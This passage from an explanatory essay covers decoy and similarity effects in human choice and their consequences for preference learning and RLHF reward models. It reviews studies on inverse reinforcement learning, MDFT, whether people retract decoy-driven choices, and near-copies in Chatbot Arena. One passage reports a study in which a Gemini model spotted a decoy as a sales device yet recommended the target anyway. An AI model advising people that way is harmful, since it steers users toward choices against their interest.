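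De Peuter and colleagues compared this learner with the Bradley–Terry model, extended to larger menus, and with two models that modify it. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, assume that people compare options only on the features that stand out. In the version De Peuter and colleagues used, these are the features that vary most across the menu. Because different features can stand out in different pairs, people may prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even though they have a single ranking of the options based on all the features.

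The other rival is the linear context logit, which Tomlinson and Benson (2020) proposed in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*. It lets the average features of the menu change how much each feature counts:

weights on this menu = w + K x̄,

where w contains the base weights, x̄ is the average of the options' features, and K describes how each average changes each weight. In Tomlinson and Benson's restaurant example, higher prices on the menu make the wine selection more important and fast service less important.

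The base weights depend on where the analyst puts zero, so they don't necessarily show what people really value. Suppose the importance of wine rises by 1 for every $10 in the average price, and is 3 when the average is $30. If the analyst enters prices unchanged, the base weight for wine is 0. If the analyst enters them as differences from $30, it is 3. Both versions make identical predictions, but in the first, diners appear not to care about wine. The analyst therefore has to decide which set of restaurants shows what diners value.

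De Peuter and colleagues also combined the linear context logit with their own learner. They tested all five models on choices between hotels, voting districts, cars and houses. The table shows each model's total error on choices held back from training, where lower is better.

| Choices | Bradley–Terry | Salient features | Linear context logit | Howes-based learner | Combined learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
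| Hotels, three at a time | 573 | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Voting districts, in pairs | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Cars, six at a time | 7,414 | 7,416 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Houses, three at a time | 103,669 | 103,711 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The improvements are small. For hotels, the Howes-based learner assigned an average probability of about 41% to the hotel people chose, compared with 39% for Bradley–Terry and 33% for random guessing. The original experimenters also designed the hotel menus to produce decoy, compromise and similarity effects, which favours models of context effects.

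The Howes-based learner did worse than the linear context logit on the voting districts, so De Peuter and colleagues combined the two. On the cars, even the combined learner did worse than the linear context logit. The researchers suspect that their networks had too few menus to learn from. They could not generate realistic new menus because some of a car's features depended on the participant, such as its price relative to the participant's income.

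A further test used the house data to measure how quickly each model could learn about one person. Each model chose up to 25 questions from those the person had already answered, picking the most informative one each time, and then predicted the remaining answers. Both of De Peuter and colleagues' learners beat all three rivals from the first question on. The linear context logit can discover some of the same effects but needs far more data. This is probably the most useful result for an assistant, which can't ask its user hundreds of questions.

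### Does it recover what people value?

Good predictions do not show that the inferred values are right, so De Peuter and colleagues looked for an independent check. The people who chose between voting districts had been asked which of the two was more compact. In the same research project, small groups had also ranked six larger sets of districts by compactness. If a learner had correctly inferred how people judge compactness, its rankings should have matched theirs.

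The researchers used Kendall's tau to measure how closely each learner's ranking matched the groups' rankings. Tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The Howes-based learner scored 0.62, so it ordered about 81% of pairs as the groups did. Bradley–Terry scored 0.16, or 58% of pairs. The salient-features model scored 0.22, the linear context logit 0.29 and the combined learner 0.53. The Howes-based learner matched the groups' rankings much more closely than the linear context logit did, although it was worse at predicting choices between districts.

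But this success depended on extra assumptions. Without them, the learner scored −0.17, so its rankings were slightly worse than random. The linear context logit scored −0.36. De Peuter and colleagues think this happened because participants had different ideas of compactness, and the models fitted these differences as context effects. They fixed it by restricting the models. In the Howes-based learner, they assumed that people almost never make mistakes when comparing attributes but estimate overall value very noisily.

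These restrictions resemble the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say a learner needs. The learner made bad inferences from the choices alone and improved after the researchers specified which part of the behaviour was noise. The comparison somewhat favoured the restricted models, because the researchers tuned the restrictions on one of the six rankings and then included that ranking in the final score.

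Even a perfect match would not settle whether a learner can tell value from error. A ranking is another piece of behaviour, and the people who made it may have had the same biases as those who compared pairs. Compactness is also a judgement about districts, not a preference about one's own life. Most importantly, participants saw only two districts at a time, so there was never a third option to act as a decoy. The test gives decent evidence that a better model of choice can recover judgements that carry over to a new task, but no evidence that the learner can remove a decoy's effect and find what a tenant would value.

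De Peuter and colleagues also had their learner recommend car structures, drainage networks and chemical reactions to simulated users. For the car structures and drainage networks, it made good recommendations after about ten questions. But the simulated users chose according to the learner's own model, so this shows only that the method works if people really choose that way.

### Recovering a process of deliberation

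Researchers have also tried to infer the hidden parts of MDFT from choices. The learner has to estimate how a person scores each option on each attribute and how much attention they give each attribute, without any record of where their attention went. Rahgooy and colleagues used a recurrent neural network, which repeats the same calculation, with each pass representing one step of deliberation. The network simulates many decisions with random shifts of attention, compares how often each option wins with how often the person chose it, and adjusts its estimates to reduce the difference.

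The researchers tested the method on choices they had generated with multialternative decision field theory (MDFT), so they knew the correct attribute scores and attention weights. The network matched the choice shares closely, but it ranked 22–31% of option pairs in the wrong order on the attributes, compared with 50% for random guessing. When the researchers gave it the correct scores, it recovered the attention weights almost perfectly.

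When the network had to learn both the scores and the attention weights, it still matched the choice shares but got the weights wrong. The typical error was about as large as estimating that someone gives three-quarters of their attention to one of two attributes when they actually divide it evenly. An older method recovered the weights better in this test, even though it usually matched the choices less well. Rahgooy and colleagues explain that many combinations of scores and weights produce similar choices. The network made these errors even though it already had the correct settings for inhibition and noise.

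In *Extending MDFT-RNN to Multi-Attribute Decisions* (July 2026), Tate, Venable and Fries extended the model to handle options with many attributes and to let researchers fix some of a person's scores while the network learns the rest. They fitted a separate model to each participant in a game about insider attacks, in which people repeatedly chose whether to attack or withdraw. Comparing the predictions with the participants' choices can show whether the model forecasts well, but not whether the learned scores are correct, because nobody knows the participants' real scores.

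Szép (2022), in *Identifying moral antecedents of decision-making in discrete choice models*, examined the same problem mathematically. Szép found four cases in which decision field theory is equivalent to a probit model whose errors follow a particular pattern:

1. The person deliberates for only one step.
2. The options are too far apart to inhibit one another.
3. Preferences do not fade from one step to the next.
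4. The menu has only two options.

In the second case, a learner cannot infer both how quickly preferences fade and how long the person deliberates from choices alone. Szép illustrates this with a model that other researchers had fitted to real data, in which preferences lost 18% of their strength at each step and deliberation lasted 112 steps. By Szép's formula, someone whose preferences never fade and who deliberates for about ten steps would make the same choices.

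Szép then simulated people who follow the general theory and tried to recover their settings. The estimates of the attribute weights were accurate, but those of the deliberation process were not. With three options, for example, the true rate of fading was 60% per step, but the average estimate was 26%. Some of the error may come from the fitting software, which often failed to find the best solution.

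This is fairly encouraging for a designer who only wants the weights. Szép's simulations supplied the attributes of each option, while Rahgooy and colleagues' network had to learn how the person perceived each option. A learner that knows each flat's size and commute, and only has to learn how much each matters, has the easier task. But if it also has to predict the next decoy's effect, it needs accurate estimates of inhibition, which Szép's simulations did not recover well. Szép recommends collecting data on attention and decision times, or simplifying the model by assuming, for example, that preferences don't fade. The simplified models can fit equally well but imply different things about how people think, so choosing one also requires an assumption that the choice data can't settle.

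### When the assumed model is slightly wrong

All these learners rely on a model of how values lead to choices, and no such model is exactly right. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how much small errors in the model matter. It considers people who make a series of decisions over time, and compares reward functions by how they rank courses of action.

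A learner that misjudges how random a person's choices are can still infer the right ranking. But a tiny error in the assumed discount rate (how much less the person values rewards that come later) can lead it to infer a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. Suppose someone values $1 next year at 95 cents today. They don't care whether they get a loan that pays them $9,500 now and costs $10,000 next year. A learner that assumes 94 cents will think the loan is worth $100 to them, and will conclude that they dislike something else about it. With a loan a thousand times larger, the mistake is $100,000. A small error about what the person's actions lead to can have similar effects.

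Skalse and Abate also prove that for a wide class of models, including the standard ones with random noise, an arbitrarily small change in observed behaviour can correspond to a completely different reward function. Some of these errors matter little in practice. If the probability that a tenant chooses one of two flats changes from 50.1% to 49.9%, the inferred order reverses, but the tenant would lose little from the mistake. Skalse and Abate's measure treats this as a complete reversal because it ignores the scale of the rewards. Their results also describe the worst case, and Skalse and Abate suggest that a learner could avoid some of these errors if its designer can safely rule out certain reward functions in advance.

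These theorems are not specific to menus, and the simple decoy correction is less sensitive to the designer's mistakes. If D adds 0.46 to A's score and the designer subtracts 0.36, the inferred gap between A and B is wrong by 0.10, or $10 a month in the example. The error grows only in proportion to the designer's mistake. It becomes serious if the decoy has the opposite effect from what the designer expects, as with the badly spaced logo.

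Skalse and Abate recommend examining learned reward functions carefully and combining behaviour with other sources of data. For decoys, researchers could ask the people who made the choices whether they still want A after seeing how D affected them. Their answers are also behaviour and need interpreting, but they are more direct evidence of whether the shift was a mistake than more choices from the same menus would be.

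## Do people stand by choices that a decoy has moved?

Suppose a tenant picks flat B when the list contains only A and B, but picks A when the decoy, D, is also there. We could show the tenant both answers and ask whether they want to change either one. If most tenants change A to B, designers who want to correct the shift have a good argument. If most keep both answers, it is harder to call the choice of A a mistake, and a learner has more reason to treat it as the tenant's own. Tenants might also change B to A, in which case they would be rejecting the inconsistency but not the choice that the decoy produced.

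### Rules people accept and then break

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) ran a test of this kind with 110 people, mostly students. Participants first saw a series of rules, drawn as diagrams in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. They then made 33 choices between lotteries paying up to $30. Finally, they saw each case in which their choices broke a rule they had accepted, and could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither. Any of these decisions could determine what they were paid.

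| Rule | What it requires | Accepted the rule (%) | Times broken by people who accepted it | Changed choices to fit (%) | Dropped the rule (%) | Left as it was (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 83 | 63 | 78 | 2 | 19 |
| Dominance | Pick a lottery that gives better chances of a high prize, however high you set the bar | 90 | 194 | 29 | 21 | 49 |
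| Transitivity | If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 83 | 41 | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| Independence | If you pick A over B, still do so when each is mixed with C in the same proportion | 83 | 96 | 34 | 16 | 47 |
| Branch independence | Ignore any part that two lotteries share | 82 | 22 | 55 | 0 | 41 |
| Consistency | If you pick A over B once, do so again | 85 | 52 | 79 | 0 | 13 |

In the remaining cases, people changed their choices but still broke the rule, or changed their choices and dropped the rule as well.

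To check that participants were not agreeing with everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule. Only 12% accepted the opposite of IIA, under which someone who picks A from all three options picks B from the pair. When people had accepted this rule and broken it, they changed their choices to fit it 14% of the time and dropped it 43% of the time. So obedience to whatever rule is on the screen does not fully explain the high figure for IIA.

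### How much of this was about decoys?

Nielsen and Rehbeck's online appendix shows that three of the four IIA questions used a decoy. The main choice was between a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $10. One decoy was a 20% chance of $7, which is worse than the second lottery but not the first. Across the three decoy questions, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 41 of 52 cases. In another version of the experiment, people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves instead of using a rule, and they changed their choices to fit the rule in 37 of 53 cases.

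This is the best evidence that people disown choices moved by a decoy, but it is weaker than it looks. Nielsen and Rehbeck's rule is stricter than the form of IIA that only requires a decoy to leave the odds between the other options unchanged. Someone who ignores the decoy and tosses a coin between two equally good lotteries keeps the odds the same but breaks the rule half the time. Some of the 52 cases were probably random choices of this kind. People also changed their choices to fit the rule in 41 of 52 cases where they had given different answers to the same question, so they may dislike being inconsistent whether or not a decoy is the cause.

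The published figures also don't show which choice people changed. A participant could become consistent by changing the choice made with the decoy to match the one made without it, or the other way round. A learner can't reliably infer whether A or B is better without this information.

The fourth question was meant to test the compromise effect, but the added lottery, a 30% chance of $8, lies between the other two. Neither original lottery became the middle option, so the question provides little evidence about whether people stand by compromise choices.

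Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, repeated the IIA part online with 451 Americans. This time 78% accepted IIA, but 51% accepted its opposite, so at least 29% accepted two contradictory rules. People who had accepted IIA and broken it changed their choices to follow it in 21% of cases on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. In the original experiment, these figures were 71% and 17%. People still favoured IIA over its opposite, but most did not act on it. Bayle and colleagues suggest that online participants pay less attention, which is plausible. Still, the difference between 71% and 21% is too large for a designer to rely on either figure as the share of decoy-driven choices that people would take back.

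### A rule that many people keep breaking

People don't treat every broken rule as a mistake. In two of their questions about the independence rule, Nielsen and Rehbeck offered a choice between $10 for certain and an 80% chance of $13.50, and a choice between a 25% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $13.50. The second question divides both chances in the first by four, so the rule requires people to choose the same prize in both. But many people take the certain $10 in the first and the chance of $13.50 in the second.

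In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people problems of a related kind, devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Each person then read an argument against their position and chose again. Breaking the rule remained the most common pattern. The study was small and the choices were hypothetical, but Bayle and colleagues cite two larger recent studies with similar results. In one, 147 people made choices for real money. Sixty broke the rule before reading the arguments, and 61 did afterwards. Many people changed their choices after reading, but 32 of the 60 rule-breakers switched to following the rule while 33 of the other 87 people switched to breaking it.

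*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) explains that the two lines of research use different methods. Nielsen and Rehbeck first asked people to accept rules in the abstract, whereas the other method confronts people directly with their own choices. But method does not fully explain their different results, because Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants changed their choices much less often for independence than for IIA. Slovic and Tversky's result is therefore poor evidence that people would defend choices moved by a decoy. It does show that people can be persuaded in either direction. A fair test with decoys would include the best argument for keeping the shifted choice, which Nielsen and Rehbeck did not offer.

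The lottery result also may not carry over to flats. Participants accepted IIA for lotteries with known chances and prizes, where an extra option reveals nothing about the others. The diner who switches to steak after hearing about the snails has a good reason to reject IIA, and so does the guest who won't take the last apple. An assistant could not assume that 83% of people want to follow IIA in a restaurant. Choosing between flats with complete and accurate listings is closer to choosing between lotteries, but no calculation shows how many minutes a square metre is worth.

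### What happens when people have time to change their minds

Gaudeul and Crosetto (2023), in *Fast, Then Slow*, let people revise their choices without mentioning any rule. Participants had to buy a fixed amount of petrol and kept whatever money was left, so the best offer was the one with the lowest price per litre. The decoy contained the same amount as the target but cost more. Participants had 20 seconds to choose and could change their choice at any time. The computer picked one of those seconds at random and paid them according to the offer they had selected at that moment. If they had not selected anything by then, they got a random offer.

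In the first experiment, with 111 people, the target's lead over the competitor rose to about 25 percentage points in the first few seconds and then fell almost to zero, mostly because people changed their minds. In a second experiment with 198 people, the effect fell to about a third of its peak. It persisted only when the target and competitor cost the same per litre.

An early click on the target is sensible under these rules because it protects participants from being given the decoy, and the target is the only offer they already know to be better than another. They then drop it if a closer look shows that the competitor is cheaper. This fits the view that people use the decoy as information until they have better information. It is harder to reconcile with MDFT, in which the target's advantage grows as deliberation continues.

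A preference learner trained on the first clicks would learn a large decoy effect, while one trained on the final choices from the first experiment would learn almost none. But choosing between petrol offers has a right answer that people can find by looking longer. Two flats that a tenant likes equally are more like the offers with equal prices, where the effect lasted. That doesn't show that people endorse the effect, since they had nothing to gain by changing their choice.

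### Reasons, warnings and advice

Asking people to think harder can also strengthen the effect, as it did for Simonson's students who expected to justify their choices. Hao and Lewis's explanation of dominance did not weaken it. Someone who sees only one menu can justify choosing A without noticing any inconsistency. So if a designer asks users to explain a choice, their explanations may reflect the decoy more than the choice itself did. Showing users the choices they made from two different menus is a better check.

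A language model can also give people bad reasons. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports experiments by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) with 3,793 adults in the UK and US. In one question, participants chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print and online subscription for $125. Half of them also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription for $125. Some participants had no help, some could consult a version of Google's Gemini model, some had to consult it, and some had to consult a version that asked questions instead of giving answers.

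Among people who chose without help, the decoy reduced the cheap subscription's share by about 10 points, from 78% to 68%. The target's share did not rise, so the lost share must have gone to the decoy itself. Among people who had to consult the ordinary model, the cheap subscription's share fell by about 30 points, from 85% to 55%. In the condition without the decoy, the model sometimes warned that the expensive option was there to make the cheap one look good. When the decoy was present, the model correctly identified it as a device for selling the target but recommended the target anyway. The version that asked questions did not clearly strengthen or weaken the decoy's effect.

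These comparisons are uncertain because 94% of the people without help finished the study, but only 70% of those who had to use the ordinary model did. BIT calculates that, in the worst case, the people who left could account for the difference. When participants later chose between gym memberships without any help, the size of the decoy effect did not differ significantly between the groups. The model had not helped with decoys earlier, so there was no benefit to carry over. In a question about booking a meeting room, it did reduce the influence of money already spent, but that improvement did not carry over to a later question answered without the model.

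### Can whoever controls the menu extract money?

One argument for correcting the effect does not depend on what people say when they reflect. Suppose an assistant copies the decoy effect exactly, so that it scores A 0.46 higher than B when D is listed and 0.46 lower when B's decoy, E, is listed. Suppose also that each $10 in fees lowers an option's score by 0.1.

1. The assistant has reserved B. The letting agent lists D and offers to change the reservation to A for $40. A's lead of 0.46 is worth more than the fee, so the assistant accepts.
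2. The agent replaces D with E and offers to change the reservation back to B for another $40. B now leads by 0.46, so the assistant accepts again.
3. The assistant has the same reservation as at the start and has spent $80 of the tenant's money. The agent can repeat the process.

Philosophers and economists call this a money pump. The tenant has lost out on any of the four views, because even someone who thinks that the decoy helps to form a genuine preference must accept that B is better than B with $80 less. But if D leads a tenant to pay $40 more for A in a single sale, and the tenant is happy there, whether they have lost anything depends on which view is right.

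The pump works only under fairly strict conditions. The agent must know which option each decoy favors and charge less for a switch than the decoy makes it seem worth. The flats must stay available, and no rival can offer the same switch for free. The chooser must also respond to each new menu without remembering the last one. These conditions are unlikely to all hold for long. People tend to place extra value on what they already have, which makes them less willing to switch, and most would notice that they were paying to return to where they began. In Slovic's review, reversals between bets disappeared in markets where traders repeatedly lost money from them.

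The effect's small size also limits the losses. Gaudeul and Crosetto found that the decoy's influence mostly faded when choosing the target cost people money, and in the British wine purchases the shift was only about one percentage point. Sellers can't bankrupt anyone this way, though they can still profit from small shifts across many customers.

An assistant that copies people's quick choices is easier to exploit than the people are, because a seller can send it thousands of menus to learn how it responds, and it may have no memory of earlier trades. But the designer can stop the money pump without removing the decoy effect. The assistant could refuse to pay for an option it has already given up, or switch only to a flat that ranks higher on every menu. The argument therefore rules out copying the effect without safeguards, but it doesn't show whether A or B is better for the tenant. A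 rule against paying to return to an earlier option also wouldn't stop an agent from using D to make one overpriced sale.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better test would use things people will receive and have no formula for comparing, such as headphones or weekend trips. On separate days, each participant would choose between A and B alone, with a decoy that favors A, and with a decoy that favors B. They would also make the choice without a decoy a second time, to measure how often they change their minds anyway. For the compromise effect, the added option would be extreme, making A the middle option on one day and B on another.

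The researchers would then show participants pairs of their own answers, including some that already agreed, let them change either answer or neither, and record which one they changed. If decoys cause mistakes, people should mostly change the choice they made with the decoy present, and more often than people whose answers differed in the opposite direction. If they change either answer about equally often, they want consistency but have no settled preference for the learner to recover. If they keep both, it becomes hard to defend treating the effect as an error.

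To find out whether people had used the menu as information, researchers could tell a random half of the participants that a seller had planted the third option. If people had used the menu this way, those who were told should be more likely to withdraw their choice than those who weren't.

The study would need about 2,400 participants. In one of Hao and Lewis's experiments, 22% of people switched to the option the decoy favored and 15% switched away from it. If the 15% were just wavering, and as many people wavered in the other direction, the decoy caused only about a third of the switches to the option it favored. A 30-point difference in how often people take back switches caused by the decoy and switches caused by wavering would then appear as a difference of less than 10 points between the two groups. A study with 2,400 participants would have an 80% chance of detecting that.

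## What reward learning loses by assuming the menu does not matter

Such an experiment would help designers decide whether to correct for decoys. Most reward models currently make no such correction, because they score each response as if the alternatives made no difference. The harm from this assumption depends on the type of context effect. Most of the evidence concerns similarity effects. These can occur without any mistake by the people choosing, but a learner that follows Luce's rule can still draw the wrong conclusion from their choices.

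### How near-copies split the vote

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) restates the red bus problem using "dog", "cat" and "feline" as guesses at someone's favourite pet. Adding "feline" should not make anyone less likely to choose "dog", but Luce's rule predicts that it will. The problem is hard to avoid with text, because we can reword almost any answer without changing its meaning.

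The error matters more when a learner infers scores from choices. Suppose 60% of people want a detailed answer and 40% want a short one, and nobody minds which of several detailed answers they get.

| Answers on the menu | Choose each detailed answer (%) | Choose the short answer (%) | Fitted lead of a detailed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detailed, one short | 60 | 40 | 0.41 |
| Two detailed, one short | 30 | 40 | −0.29 |
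| Three detailed, one short | 20 | 40 | −0.69 |

The second row uses Xu and colleagues' figures. People's tastes don't change across the three rows, but in the last two the short answer gets the higher score because the people who prefer detailed answers are split between them. A language model trained to get high scores would learn to write the short answers that most people don't want.

This problem is more likely when a language model already writes what most people want. Suppose 80% of its answers are the popular kind and people choose from four at a time. On menus with both kinds, 66% of the answers are the popular kind, but people still choose that kind only 60% of the time. Under Luce's rule, they would choose it 66% of the time if both kinds were equally good, so the learner gives it a lower reward. In simulations with these proportions, training on longer menus produced a model that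 consistently wrote the less popular kind.

Xu and colleagues also tested this with real text. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 gave shorter answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. They simulated annotators by having GPT-4 choose among the answers, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. It chose GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time, however many of them were on the menu.

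The researchers trained one reward model on 800 menus with one answer each from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and another on 800 menus with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. On new pairs, the first picked the preferred answer about 70% of the time, which is close to the best possible score when 30% of choices go the other way. The second did worse than guessing and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher, because the three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer got 30%.

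The experiment shows that a standard reward model can fail this way on ordinary text. It used one question and simulated annotators, so it doesn't measure how often the problem occurs in practice.

### Why pairs mostly avoid the problem

If people see only two answers at a time, two detailed answers never split their supporters while competing with a short one. A pair with one of each kind gives the correct 60/40 split, and a pair of the same kind gives an even split, from which the learner correctly infers that the two are equally good. Xu and colleagues accept that the usual method of training on pairs largely escapes the problem, but worry that the problem leaves developers little room to change the method.

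Letting people choose from a longer menu and then converting each choice into pairs does not help in the example from Xu and colleagues, who suggest that this might be more robust but warn that it could have other flaws. If 40% pick the short answer and 30% pick each detailed one, the short answer beats each detailed answer by 40 wins to 30, and the fitted gap is the same as before. Lambert reports that almost all developers reduce their data to pairs whatever the interface, so a data set of pairs may still contain this error. Asking people to rank all three answers would fix it, because the 60% who want detail would put both detailed answers above the short one.

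Changing the training algorithm can cause trouble even with genuine pairs. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, behaves like the standard method: it works with pairs and can fail with longer menus. Inclusive learning has a different aim, which is to produce each kind of answer as often as people prefer it. It treats the log-probability of an answer as its score. If 60% of people prefer a kind of answer that has 10 possible wordings, and the other kind has n wordings, the trained model produces the popular kind with probability

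15 / (15 + n).

With 10 wordings of each kind, this gives the correct 60%, but raising the less popular kind to 100 wordings lowers the figure to 13%. This happens because the model matches the odds between individual answers, and the less popular kind now has more of them. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers, since there are many more ways to word a thousand-word answer than a ten-word one. They prove a similar result for another method, sequence likelihood calibration.

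### Giving duplicates less weight

Xu and colleagues left the remedy to later work, but robotics researchers had already proposed one for a related problem. Robots often infer what people want from the routes they choose, using Luce's rule under the name of the Boltzmann model. Many possible routes are nearly identical, so the rule gives too much probability to any region that contains a lot of them. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, divide each route's weight by its total similarity to all the routes available, including itself:

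P(route) ∝ e^reward / Σ similarity.

If one route passes to the left of an obstacle and three equally good, nearly identical routes pass to the right, the left route has a weight of 1 and each right route has a weight of 1/3. The left route therefore keeps its probability of one half, whereas Luce's rule would give it a quarter.

To test this, the researchers asked people online to pick a route across a small grid. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Another group saw two more routes on the right, and 41% of them went left. For this second group, Luce's rule predicted 23% and the new model predicted 47.5%. The group had only 37 people, so the margin of error is about 16 points, but the result is still hard to reconcile with Luce's rule.

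The new model was not always better at inferring what people wanted. Twelve people showed a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee, for example by keeping it away from a laptop. The robot could not consider every possible movement, so it compared each demonstration with a random sample. In two of the three tasks, the robot's conclusions from a single demonstration depended less on the sample when it used the new model. Bobu and colleagues found the opposite when they pooled all 12 demonstrations.

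Duplicates can also mislead a reward model that learns from genuine pairs. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example with three answers, where 40% of people rank them XYZ, 30% ZXY and 30% YZX, with some noise in their choices. The table shows how often each answer wins, counting an answer as winning half the time against itself.

| Answer | Against X (%) | Against Y (%) | Against Z (%) | Average (%) | Average with a copy of Z added (%) |
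|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 64 | 45 | 53 | 51 |
| Y | 36 | 50 | 64 | 50 | 53 |
| Z | 55 | 36 | 50 | 47 | 48 |

When every pair appears equally often, the standard method ranks answers by their average win rate. Suppose a crowd prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and X ranks first. Adding a copy of Z then puts Y first, because Y does well against Z and is now compared with it twice. The ranking changes because a single score per answer cannot fit these preferences. If one set of scores fitted every pair, the copy would make hardly any difference. The change is not a context effect in people, since nobody has changed how they choose between any two answers.

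Procaccia and colleagues correct for this by weighting each answer according to how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Exact copies split one answer's weight, so X returns to first place. The researchers prove that adding a sufficiently close copy barely changes the scores learned this way.

Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard reward model scored romance highest on the original data but art highest after they added near-copies. The weighted version gave roughly the same scores both times. They designed the case to show the problem, and they say it does not indicate how common near-copies are in practice. Their theory requires many comparisons of each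 pair, but a newly generated response often appears in only one.

These remedies are meant for duplicates, and applying them to a decoy could make the learner's reward estimates worse. Suppose a learner applied Bobu and colleagues' rule to the flats and treated the decoy, D, as almost identical to A. It would halve A's weight and predict that adding D lowers A's share, but people choose A more often when D is added. To explain the observed 60/38 split, the learner would have to infer that A's reward exceeds B's by 1.15, compared with 0.46 under Luce's rule and zero when people choose between A and B alone. Before correcting for an added option, a designer therefore needs to know whether people see it as a real rival or as clearly inferior.

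### Near-copies in Chatbot Arena

The largest test with human feedback comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbot answers and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to give each language model a Bradley–Terry score and ranks the models on a leaderboard. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1.8 million votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024 to test whether votes between related models are more one-sided than the scores predict.

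This should happen if similar options are easier to compare, as with Savage's two bicycles. There is no third answer to cause a context effect, but the same similarity that makes a near-copy split the vote should also make a direct comparison with it more decisive. The researchers added a multiplier k to the standard formula:

log-odds that i beats j = k × (score of i − score of j).

They set k to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for three types of related models. They had to group the pairs this way because Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' theorem implies that pairwise votes alone are not enough to determine how every option is correlated with every other.

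| Relationship | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 |

A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted 55% win rate into 57%, and a predicted 70% into 76%. For example, the larger version of Llama 3 beat the smaller one in 64.7% of their decisive votes, compared with the 60.3% predicted from their results against the same other models.

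Correlated noise can explain this, as in Natenzon's model of the frogs. If two models write in much the same way, a voter who dislikes that style will mark both down, and this shared error cancels when the voter compares them. If the errors for unrelated models are independent, the multiplier is

k = 1 / √(1 − ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of the two related models. A multiplier of 1.37 implies a correlation of 0.47.

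Bakshi and colleagues found that similar wording and formatting predicted decisive votes better than similar meaning did. But we can't tell from their data whether individual voters find similar answers easier to compare, or whether voters differ in how much they like the features that related models share.

The size of the effect for versions also depends on how one treats ties. Voters called a tie in 44% of comparisons between versions, compared with 35% between unrelated models. The figure of 1.37 leaves ties out, and counting each tie as half a win for each model reduces it to 1.19. A smaller, newer set of votes from 2025 gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, which are consistent with the first set but less certain.

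Correcting the scores hardly changed the leaderboard, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. No model moved more than three places, and no two related models swapped order. The loss is greater for a lab that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one, since the standard scores put these odds too close to even. In the researchers' simulations, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate within three percentage points. Votes comparing the two versions with other models left an error of about 2.5 points even with unlimited data, unless the lab applied the multiplier.

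### A third answer on the menu

Because Arena presents only two answers, its votes cannot show whether a near-copy takes choices mainly from the answer it resembles. Bakshi and colleagues tested this by having four language models judge answers to 200 questions, choosing from menus of two or three. The key comparison was between two menus of three. One contained an answer, a second answer from a related model, and an outsider. The other replaced the second answer with one from an unrelated model of similar strength.

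When the researchers pooled all the questions, having the relative on the menu raised the log-odds of choosing the outsider over the first answer by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), enough to turn an even split into about 52.5 to 47.5. When they compared odds within each question, the average shift was only 0.03 and could have been zero, although two of the four judges showed a clear shift of 0.12.

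Pooling across questions can create a shift even if Luce's rule holds for each question. Suppose two related models are three times as strong as the outsider on half the questions and a third as strong on the other half, while an unrelated model is as strong as the outsider on every question.

| Third answer from | First model's share (%) | Outsider's share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated model | 37 | 31 |
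| Related model | 31 | 37 |

The odds between the first model and the outsider are 3 to 1 on half the questions and 1 to 3 on the other half, regardless of which third answer is present. But the related model is chosen mostly on questions where the first model is also strong. In the judges' data, related models tended to do well on the same questions, so this probably explains part of the pooled shift.

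Reward models score an answer to a particular question, while Arena scores a model across all questions, so Bakshi and colleagues treat it only as a hypothesis that reward models misjudge near-copies. Such errors would matter because developers often ask annotators to compare two responses from the same language model. They looked for the effect in 177,467 human comparisons of summaries. Comparisons between two summaries from the same model had a multiplier of 1.17, but the multiplier fell to 1.02 in the part of the data meant for training, and other checks also counted against a similarity effect. The researchers call the test inconclusive.

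Some evidence comes from the PRISM data set, in which 1,396 people rated two to four chatbot answers on one screen. Adding a related model's answer clearly helped unrelated models in only one case, when the related pair was Claude 2.0 and 2.1. This tests the similarity effect, because the added answer was a near-copy and not an inferior option. Bakshi and colleagues call it a decoy test.

### Unstable labels and accuracy scores

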